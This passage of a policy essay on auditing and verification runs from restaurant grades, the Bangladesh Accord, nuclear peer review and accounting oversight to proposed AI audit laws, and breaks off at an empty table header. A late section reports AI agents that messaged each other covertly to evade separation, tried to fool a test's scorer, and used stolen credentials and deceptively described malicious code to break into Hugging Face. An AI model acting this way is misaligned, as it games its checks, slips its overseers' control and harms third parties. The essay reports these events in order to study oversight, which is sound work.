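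The reanalysis is more convincing, but it does not show that grades have no effect on health. Hospital admissions for food poisoning are rare and vary widely from year to year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Ho and colleagues' estimate of the effect of compulsory grades over the longer period runs from a 14 per cent fall in admissions to a 23 per cent rise. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The Los Angeles evidence therefore supports the claim that publication changed how customers and restaurants behaved, but it does not establish whether fewer people became ill.

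Restaurant grades can also lose their meaning over time. The Transparency Policy Project describes research by Daniel Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. If nearly every restaurant has an A, diners learn little from the grade.

How results are published also affects how people respond to them. San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores were already public when researchers arranged to show them on Yelp, the review site. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, intentions to buy from restaurants with low scores then fell by 12 per cent compared with other restaurants. A warning message shown only for the restaurants with the worst scores reduced intentions by a further 9 per cent and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

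### The Bangladesh Accord

Diners can punish a dirty restaurant by eating elsewhere. Garment workers in Bangladesh had much less power over unsafe buildings, and shoppers did not know which factory had made their clothes. The companies that ordered the clothes had that power. In May 2013, weeks after Rana Plaza collapsed, clothing brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding five-year agreement.

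More than 200 companies eventually joined, including H&M, Primark and Inditex, the owner of Zara. Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed along with Bangladeshi unions. Companies and unions had equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, and the International Labour Organization supplied a neutral chair. Each company contributed according to how much it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. The factories neither chose nor paid the inspectors, and the chief inspector could not also work for a brand, a union or a factory.

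Engineers examined each factory's structure, wiring and fire protection. The chief inspector had two weeks to write a report and share it with the factory's managers, its workers' representatives and the brands. Within six weeks of the inspection, the steering committee had to publish the report together with the factory's repair plan, if it had one. The published plans listed individual defects, each with a deadline and current status. If inspectors found a severe and immediate danger, they had to tell managers and workers' representatives at once.

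A factory that refused to make repairs received warnings, and if it still refused, every company in the Accord had to stop buying from it. Dozens of factories lost business this way. The brands also had duties, including agreeing on commercial terms that made repairs affordable. Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and in 2016 they brought two cases. Both were settled, and in one the brand paid $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at its suppliers.

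By the autumn of 2014 the engineers had inspected 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards. Production had to stop in 17 buildings because their structures were too weak, and factories in another 110 had to reduce the weight on their floors immediately. The programme grew to about 1,600 factories with some two million workers. When the first agreement ended in 2018, factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards found in their first inspections, but only about one factory in ten had completed every repair. Most factories had missed their original deadlines.

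We know about the delays because the Accord published them. In 2015 four labour groups used the repair plans to check the suppliers H&M rated most highly, and found most of them behind schedule. A certificate or a grade would not have been enough for this, because the groups needed to compare each repair with its scheduled date.

As in Gujarat, publication was only one part of the design, so nobody can say how much it achieved alone. There was also no control group, and a second group of brands, mainly North American, ran its own inspections at the same time. A factory's strongest incentive was probably the threat of losing all its Accord customers at once. Publication made that threat more credible, because people could have seen if a brand kept buying from a dangerous factory.

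Factory owners complained that brands demanded expensive repairs while continuing to push for low prices. Subcontractors that made clothes for the brands' official suppliers were largely outside the programme. The inspections also did not cover boilers at first. The Accord began to add them only after a boiler exploded in July 2017 at Multifabs, a factory in the Accord, and killed at least ten people.

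Bangladesh's government and factory owners also objected to foreign companies and unions policing the country's industry. A second agreement followed in 2018. After a court case, the Accord handed its local work to a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, in June 2020. Factory owners sit on the council's board alongside brands and unions, so the inspected parties now help govern the inspections. A new international accord has kept the brands' commitments legally binding since 2021, and a programme for Pakistan began in 2023.

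### Private reports in the nuclear industry

The American nuclear industry chose to keep its own safety reviews secret. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to review one another's safety. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team, which includes people who do the same jobs at other plants, watches operators at work, interviews staff, and rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. The report goes only to the plant's managers and senior executives.

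The case for secrecy is that people speak more frankly in private. An operator may tell a visiting colleague that the night shift skips a step in a procedure, but would hesitate if the remark might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. A plant may also invite closer scrutiny if a bad report will not frighten its neighbours. In the terms of the formula, a lower p may lead to a higher d. This is plausible but hard to test, because outsiders cannot compare what INPO's teams hear with what a public inspector would have heard.

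INPO puts pressure on plants in other ways. Chief executives meet privately each year and learn how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant would threaten the whole industry.

This pressure can take a long time to work. INPO privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result because the people it reported to did not act. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The following year INPO's president sent a scathing assessment to the board of the company that ran the plant, and the company's two top executives left soon afterwards.

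The regulator can read INPO's reports under an agreement between the two bodies but does not publish them. A campaign group sued to obtain some of the reports INPO had given the regulator, but an appeals court ruled against it in 1992. Still, people living near a plant do not have to rely on INPO alone, because the regulator keeps its own inspectors at every plant, publishes their findings, and can order a shutdown without INPO's help.

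Even with both systems in place, serious problems can go unrepaired. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Someone without access to INPO's reports could not tell whether its teams had missed the warning signs or had raised them and been ignored, which is important for deciding how far to trust the next review.

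AI developers could use a private channel for near misses and half-understood warnings, but they lack two things that help INPO. Nuclear companies mostly served their own regions when they founded INPO, so they could share a safety lesson without helping a competitor, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. And no AI regulator has permanent inspectors in every frontier company. If private reports replaced public ones under these conditions, only the company and perhaps a few of its rivals could act on them. A safer arrangement would keep staff names and the details of minor mistakes private, send all serious findings to a regulator, and publish any confirmed breach that the company had not fixed by a set date.

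### What an AI evaluator may need to withhold

Publishing some parts of an AI evaluation could do harm. ISED's guidance on this problem, part of a series by members of an international network of government AI institutes, recommends publishing as much as possible by default. At a minimum, evaluators should state the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the version and settings of the model, the limits and statistical uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

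The first three rows of the table below are based on ISED's grounds for withholding material. The other two are common in practice but are not in ISED's guidance, which focuses on evaluation design.

| Material | Reason to withhold it | What the evaluator can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks | They could teach an attacker | How it built and validated the test, with harmless invented examples |
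| Methods for getting past safeguards | They work as instructions | A general description of the attacks and their success rate |
| Secret test questions | Developers may train later models on them | Part of the set, and the model's score on the rest |
| Trade secrets | Competitors could copy them | What kind of records it examined and what it concluded |
| Unrepaired security flaws | Attackers could use them | How serious the flaw is, and a date for publishing the details |

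ISED proposes different levels of detail for three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, without instructions for misuse. Governments and other trusted bodies may receive more sensitive material under controls, and the developer may need everything to repair the model. Brundage and colleagues propose similar tiers but base them on what the company needs to keep confidential, whereas ISED bases its exceptions on the harm that publication could do to other people or to the test itself.

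Companies can abuse trade secrecy more easily than other grounds for redaction, because an embarrassing fact is often also confidential. A useful test is whether a competitor could build something better after reading the passage. This test would let a company redact a description of a new training method, but not the fact that its safety team had only four days to examine a model, because a competitor would learn nothing from it about how to build one.

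A security flaw usually justifies delaying publication of the details, but not withholding them permanently. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give its maker about 90 days to repair it before they publish. Flaws in AI models may justify a longer delay, because a way around one company's safeguards sometimes works on other companies' models, and a developer that has released a model's weights cannot recall every copy. The evaluator could still report immediately that the safeguards failed and how many attempts it took.

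### Who decides, and how to report a redaction

ISED leaves the decision to withhold material to the evaluator. This is sensible for dangerous content and secret tests, which the evaluator understands at least as well as the developer. Trade secrets are harder for the evaluator to judge, because an outsider may not notice that a harmless-looking number reveals a model's design. The developer knows what a number would reveal, but has a reason to exaggerate it.

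One solution is to let the developer propose redactions and the evaluator decide. The developer would have to give a reason from a short agreed list that excludes reputational damage. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disputes until a standard-setting body exists. A short deadline would be essential, since a company that could prolong a dispute for three months might keep a finding secret until it had replaced the model. If the deadline passed without a decision, the evaluator could publish everything except material that might endanger third parties.

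Readers also need to know how the redactions affect the conclusion. An evaluator can explain this without revealing secrets. For example, it might say that it removed two passages describing an attack without affecting its findings, or that it removed one finding at the company's request, which makes the published version more favourable than the full report.

The earlier example of 1,000 safety claims, 200 of them false, shows how much such a statement can help readers. A strong verifier finds and reports 144 of the false claims. If companies can remove half of those findings without telling anyone, readers see 928 apparently clean reports, of which 128 (13.8 per cent) cover a false claim. If the verifier must say whenever a finding has been removed, readers can set those 72 reports aside. The risk for the remaining clean reports then returns to 6.5 per cent, the same as if the companies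 had removed nothing.

A company might try to suppress the statement as well. A standard form with fixed questions would make that harder. If every evaluator had to say whether the developer had asked for a finding to be removed, readers would know that an answer existed, so Milgrom's argument would apply again and a blank would be suspicious. ISED expects report templates to become more common but warns that they must be flexible enough for different kinds of evaluation. A few compulsory questions about redaction would still allow that flexibility.

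The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short string of characters calculated from the text. The string does not reveal what the report contains, but changing even one word would produce a different string. A court or regulator that later obtained the report could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the text since the hash was published.

Publishing a finding is of limited use if nobody has to respond to it. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to include recommendations for repair. The reports could also list, as the Accord's plans do, each repair's deadline, its current status and the person responsible. Large customers could then enforce the repairs, as the clothing brands do under the Accord. Governments, for example, could commit in their contracts to stop using a model if its developer misses the deadline for fixing a serious problem.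 They would have to agree to this in advance, because by the time a problem is found they might depend on the model too heavily to give it up.

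## Who supervises the verifiers

People who rely on a verifier's report seldom see the work behind it, so they cannot tell whether the verifier spent a month or an afternoon on a company's records. Fields that have long used outside verifiers usually have someone who checks the verifiers too.

### Tools and the failures they catch

| Tool | How it works | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
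|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | A recognised body examines the verifier's staff and procedures, and may watch it at work | Unqualified staff, missing procedures | Leniency when nobody is watching |
| Licensing | A government decides who may do the work, and on what terms | Incompetent or conflicted applicants | Standards that slip after the licence arrives |
| Back-checks | Someone else repeats a sample of the measurements | Invented or careless results | Anything outside the original measurements |
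| File inspection | A supervisor reads the verifier's working papers | Conclusions without evidence, skipped steps | Well-forged evidence |
| Liability | A court makes the verifier pay for losses | Negligence that caused provable harm | Failures that have not yet hurt anyone |
| Removal | The verifier loses the right to practise | Nothing by itself | Whatever the other tools have missed |

A back-check repeats the auditor's measurement, while a file inspection reviews the auditor's records. In Gujarat, an inspector who read the auditors' files would probably have found a plausible number in every box, and only a second measurement showed that many of the numbers were false. File inspection is better at exposing an opinion that no evidence supports, such as a statement about stock in a warehouse that no auditor visited. It also works where nobody can repeat the original work, as with an interview.

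Removal makes the other tools effective, but it is hard to use against a verifier that clients cannot easily replace. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large accounting firms. Three years later KPMG, one of the four, admitted selling illegal tax shelters. Federal prosecutors accepted $456 million and a promise of reform instead of a conviction, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared destroying another firm. AI evaluation has the same problem, because losing one or two organisations would remove much of the available expertise.

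### The accounting board

Before Enron failed, American accountants largely supervised each other. The big firms reviewed one another's quality controls, and Deloitte published a favourable review of Andersen's about a month after Enron's bankruptcy. Congress replaced this system in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation with legal powers. A firm must register with the board before it can audit a company listed in the United States.

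The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial markets regulator, appoints the board's five members and approves its rules and budget, which was about $400 million for 2025. Most of the money comes from a levy on listed companies in proportion to their market value. The levy pays only for supervision, and each company still hires and pays its own auditor, so the board is meant to make the client-pays model safer rather than replace it.

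Inspectors visit a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. They choose some audits because they look risky and others at random, then read the working papers and question the staff. The board publishes cases in which auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion, but doesn't name the client. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

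| Year of inspection | Inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% |
| 2021 | 34% |
| 2022 | 40% |
| 2023 | 46% |
| 2024 | 39% |

The rates were lower at the four largest firms, at 26 per cent in 2023 and 20 per cent in 2024.

A deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts were false. If an auditor accepts a client's claim to own 10,000 machines without counting them, the audit is deficient even if all the machines are there. From 2004 to 2021, the board's inspections uncovered only about one restatement for every 19 deficient audits. Inspected audits are also riskier than average, and the deficiency rate can rise because inspectors have become stricter. The deficiency still matters, because an auditor who didn't count the machines would have signed even if the company had invented them.

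There is some evidence that inspection improves audits. Several countries long refused to admit the board's inspectors, so Lamoreaux (2016) could compare foreign auditors of American-listed companies who were subject to inspection with those who were not. Those subject to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries that refused inspectors differ from the others in other ways too, but the result suggests that the prospect of an inspection makes auditors stricter.

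The prospect of inspection also tempts auditors to cheat. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect. Some came from a former board employee whom KPMG had hired, and some from a current board employee who wanted a job at KPMG. KPMG staff then reviewed the files for those audits again. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in its training exams. A cooling-off period before inspectors could join the firms they inspect might have prevented some of this.

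Inspecting a sample of audits works well in accounting because large firms carry out hundreds of them. Suppose inspectors read 5 per cent of audits and recognise 80 per cent of the bad ones they read. Each bad audit then has a 4 per cent chance of being caught. A firm with 100 bad audits has a 98 per cent chance of having at least one caught, but a firm with five has only an 18 per cent chance. An AI evaluator may complete no more than five audits a year, so its supervisor would have to inspect nearly all of them.

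The board's budget makes its position look more secure than it is. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court let the board continue but struck down the rule that allowed the SEC to remove members only for good cause. The SEC can now remove them at will, and the board's chair left in July 2025 after the SEC's chairman asked her to. That year the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision, so the board kept its powers under the 2002 law. An auditor who dislikes an inspection can therefore take the complaint to the SEC or Congress.

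### Breast implants and the certifier's duties

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to at least 300,000 women around the world. It filled many of them with a cheaper industrial gel instead of the medical-grade silicone gel described in its application. French government inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, went to prison for fraud.

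European law at the time did not require a government agency to approve such implants. Instead, the manufacturer hired a notified body, a private organisation that a national government had designated to certify medical devices. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company. TÜV Rheinland's job was to examine the implant's design file and audit PIP's quality system, its procedures for controlling production.

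TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and gave notice of its visits. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. Mas admitted that he had told staff to hide the industrial gel from the inspectors, which was easy because staff knew when they were coming.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Germany's highest civil court asked the European Court of Justice what the law had required of notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland. In February 2017 the European court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. A notified body had to take all necessary steps only if it had evidence that a device might not comply.

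This duty was least useful against a careful fraud. A certifier that announced its visits and didn't check invoices was unlikely to find the evidence that would have obliged it to look further. It also had no commercial reason to do more than the law required, since PIP could have moved to a less demanding competitor. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year, but a Paris appeal court found the same certifier negligent in 2021. That was eleven years after the fraud was discovered, which is a long time to wait for liability to correct a verifier's habits.

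The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, gave notified bodies new duties. They must audit manufacturers at least once a year and visit without notice at least once every five years, testing samples of the product during each unannounced visit. To detect fraud like PIP's, they must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material bought or made for the riskiest devices matches the number of finished devices.

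The regulation also tightened supervision of the notified bodies. Experts from the European Commission and other member states help assess each applicant, and national authorities must monitor the bodies every year, watch them at work and review a sample of their files. But the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body, so the incentive that had made a minimal inspection attractive remains.

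### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023 New York City has enforced a law on software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias each year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

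The law sets no minimum ratio. It defines which auditors count as independent, excluding anyone who helped build the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But auditors need no licence, and no agency routinely reviews their work.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Many of the other 373 employers may not use such tools, so the missing reports do not prove that they broke the law. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and the employer decides whether its tool does so. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool or has ignored the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

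Staying silent is also cheap, because the fine for a first violation is at most $500, less than a serious audit would cost. Publishing a ratio of 0.75, by contrast, could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The city department responsible had relied on complaints and received only two about these tools in roughly two years. Complaints were always going to be few, because candidates who don't know that software rejected them can't report it. The department had also looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same 32. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, three quarters of the calls never reached the right department.

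### The new rules for auditing AI

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). SB 315 applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took over 10²⁶ calculations to train. From 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in frontier model safety, but does not need a licence.

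The Illinois auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the safety framework the developer wrote. A company that sets lax limits and keeps to them could pass. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but the field has not yet agreed on any for frontier AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* does make outside testing easier in one respect, because it does not count giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation as deployment. The developer can therefore share the model for testing without first publishing the report that the law requires at deployment.

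California passed two laws on 9 September. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell or conduct certain audits. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating the more expert auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, and SB 813 expressly rules out such a duty (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The prospect of a lawsuit may still give developers a reason to hire one, because a court can treat an audit under the new standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

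The proposed federal law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is more ambitious. It would have the Commerce Department license IVOs and require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, to hire one. A lower tier of developers would need only a yearly compliance audit by an unlicensed third party. The bill went to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September.

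| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 | FRONTIER Act, top tier (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Any independent third party with demonstrated competence | Registered auditors, some of them designated as IVOs | Licensed IVOs independent of the AI industry |
| Who appoints and pays | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer |
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the law and internal controls | Controls needed to comply with state law | Whether safeguards are adequate |
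| Access owed | All materials reasonably necessary | None, but the report must describe gaps | Unredacted records, staff and systems, on request |
| What the public sees | A redacted report and summary within 30 days | Details of auditors, but no audit reports as of right | A redacted report and summary within 30 days |
| Who disciplines auditors | No dedicated supervisor | The agency, or the accountancy board for accountants | The Commerce Department, by revoking licences |

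Illinois relies mainly on pressure on the developer. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and failing to have the audit done counts as a violation. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the California bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also describes the Illinois bill. According to the analysis, the published report must name the people who worked on it, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain their methods. These disclosures may help readers spot a weak audit, but readers will see a redacted version, and no agency is specifically assigned to read the auditor's working papers.

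California's weak point resembles New York's. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lets the agency investigate a registered auditor after someone reports misconduct, but does not require routine inspections. The audit report goes to the audited company, which has little reason to complain that its auditor was too lenient. Useful complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation.

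The California legislature also weakened the rules on job moves. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids job discussions only during the audit. It does bar a person from auditing work they were materially responsible for at the company in the previous year, and no auditor may evaluate a system it helped design.

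The FRONTIER Act contains most of the tools in the first table. The Commerce Department could demand the full report and the papers behind it, and the IVO would have to send its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back an unfavourable one. The department could also order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This would be a back-check if a different organisation did it, but the bill does not require that.

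Liability is the exception, because a licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A catastrophe under the bill involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, so without immunity a single claim could bankrupt a small nonprofit evaluator, and insurers might refuse to cover the risk. But the immunity would also protect an IVO that was merely careless, so the department's inspections would have to deter carelessness, as lawsuits do elsewhere.

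California may add to its rules. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend in November 2026 whether the state should require evaluators inside the most advanced developers, and whether it should define an adequate AI audit. The second question is more urgent for supervision, because a regulator can hardly remove an auditor for poor work without a definition of adequate work.

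### AEF-1 and self-regulation

In the meantime, evaluators have their own standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which covers their independence, their access and what they may disclose. Evaluators use it to tell readers the terms of their work, such as who paid and whether the developer could block publication. AEF-1 does not prescribe which tests to run or what score counts as safe.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows the intended use of AEF-1. Transluce, a member of the forum, promises that its final report on six weeks at OpenAI will document its working conditions according to the standard, so that readers can compare them with the terms of other evaluations. The standard cannot force a developer to improve its terms, although a documented refusal may embarrass the developer.

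Self-regulation has advantages. Evaluators know which restrictions damage their work, and they can revise a checklist in weeks, while California's register will take more than two years to open. A common standard also helps small evaluators resist bad contracts, because they can point to terms that their competitors also demand.

This system is weak because evaluators fill in the form themselves. A member that answers misleadingly risks its reputation and perhaps its place in the forum, but no outside body inspects its files or can stop it from working. American accountants had a stronger system before 2002, in which they reviewed one another's working papers, but it did not catch Andersen. The forum could at least have members recheck a sample of each other's evaluations and publish the results, including the unfavourable ones.

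### Should governments license AI verifiers?

According to CNBC, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue will be tempted to "start rubber-stamping stuff", and that government oversight can prevent this. Licensing gives evaluators something to lose besides the client, and it stops developers from turning to an unlicensed firm that promises an easier audit. Fathom is arguing for its own design, since it helped to draft the FRONTIER Act and sponsored SB 813.

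The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations made a similar case when they objected to an earlier version of AB 1405. They said the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent", and they wanted auditors to work to clear standards and face reputational and legal consequences for misconduct. Their demands are a good description of what a licence would have to provide, though they can also be read as a way of delaying audits until the standards exist.

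Licensing alone does little to prevent leniency if developers can choose which licensed verifier to use. Gujarat's auditors needed qualifications and could lose their right to practise, yet many invented readings. Fathom wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers", but competition for developers' business could push every verifier towards the least scrutiny the licence allows.

To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act would require the department to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. How well this works depends on how often inadequate safeguards are discovered. Suppose leniency is worth an extra 10 per cent of a verifier's future business, as in the Gujarat example, and a lenient report leads to a disaster, and so to revocation, 1 per cent of the time.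 The verifier would still profit from leniency, because its expected loss is only about 1 per cent of its future business. Routine repeat assessments could remove that incentive by raising the chance of exposure above 10 per cent, without waiting for anyone to be hurt.

Licensing can also protect existing licence holders from competition without making their work stricter. In 1975 the SEC began to recognise certain credit rating agencies for use in its rules, but it published no clear criteria for newcomers. By the early 2000s mergers had left only three recognised agencies, and these three later gave top grades to many bad securities.

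Cost can have the same effect. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimates that running an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees from 50 auditors had to cover that, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which Accenture could easily afford but a new nonprofit could not. With 1,000 auditors, the fee would be $5,000 to $10,000. The final law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but does not provide for lower fees for small auditors.

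Strict entry rules may leave too few verifiers. So few organisations had qualified under the EU's new medical device rules by 2023 that the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates for many existing devices. The FRONTIER Act avoids a similar backlog by delaying the largest developers' duty to hire an IVO until a year after the department licenses the first one with room for a client. But if the department never licensed any, the duty would never begin.

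A licence could also fix today's methods in place while evaluators still disagree about how to test an AI agent. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for avoiding this. Each applicant would propose its own methods and would lose its licence if technology made those methods obsolete. That is better than writing a test into law, but an official who has approved one plan will find a similar plan easier to approve, which gives applicants a reason to copy approved plans. Assessments done to satisfy a law also tend towards the minimum required, as Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio.

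These objections are stronger against licensing methods than against licensing people and organisations. Officials can already judge whether an evaluator owns shares in a developer, keeps proper files or has staff who understand how models work. They are much less able to decide which test for deception is best. A cautious government could therefore begin with short provisional licences that cover conflicts of interest, competence and record-keeping. It could set fees according to the evaluator's size and let methods vary as long as evaluators publish them. There are few enough frontier audits each year that it could also have a second team repeat part of every one.

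## Outside evaluators working inside AI developers

No licensing scheme yet covers evaluators who work inside AI developers, so an evaluator has only the access and publication rights it can negotiate with the developer. The value of its report therefore depends heavily on the terms of that agreement.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In August 2026, three outsiders published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face the month before. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research and took part under a contract with METR. The report describes the investigators' working conditions as well as the attack.

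OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

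OpenAI invited the investigators for two days at the end of July. After they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, OpenAI had them back on 5 August and again on 15 August, for two days each time. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models. Brundage and colleagues expect some entire AAL-1 audits to cost that much, so even this unpaid investigation depended on the company for most of its resources.

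OpenAI gave the investigators the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied more on several occasions. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not question. OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either.

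The extra visits improved the findings. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. Until then, the investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a recurring word in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They then learned that it was an agent's name, which usually referred to the agent coordinating much of the work. With only the original two days, they might well have missed this.

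The investigators also tested whether their evidence was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, although most of the transcripts had small gaps. Other verifiers could use this method when they must rely on records selected by the party they are verifying. It works best when the two sets of records come from different sources, but here OpenAI supplied both.

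Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words that a model processes), far more than three people could read in six days. So the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had also run the remaining 5 per cent or so of the agents in the incident. They wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt's complaint on X that the output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

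Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies but say they cannot rule them out. Ghanem and Al-Bander similarly warn, in their model of audits, that a checker from the same model family will tend to miss the same faults. Having another developer's model reread a sample of the transcripts would reduce the risk, but OpenAI would have to let that model process its confidential records.

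The investigation covered seven questions about what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July. By agreement with OpenAI, it left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. It also left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The report is therefore good evidence of what happened at Hugging Face but weak evidence on whether it could happen again. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that an investigation covering the causes as well could take weeks or months.

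OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report.

Wijk and colleagues also admit they worried about discouraging developers from inviting in outsiders after future incidents. This worry affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

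### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "deep access" to its internal models and systems and saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. OpenAI had published principles for third-party assessments by the end of September. Apollo Research welcomed such moves at the time but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

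The terms differ considerably between the four evaluators. The table combines OpenAI's announcement, as ITPro and Zvi quote it, with Transluce's account of its terms. Some of the details for Apollo come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. A dash means these accounts do not give the term.

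| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
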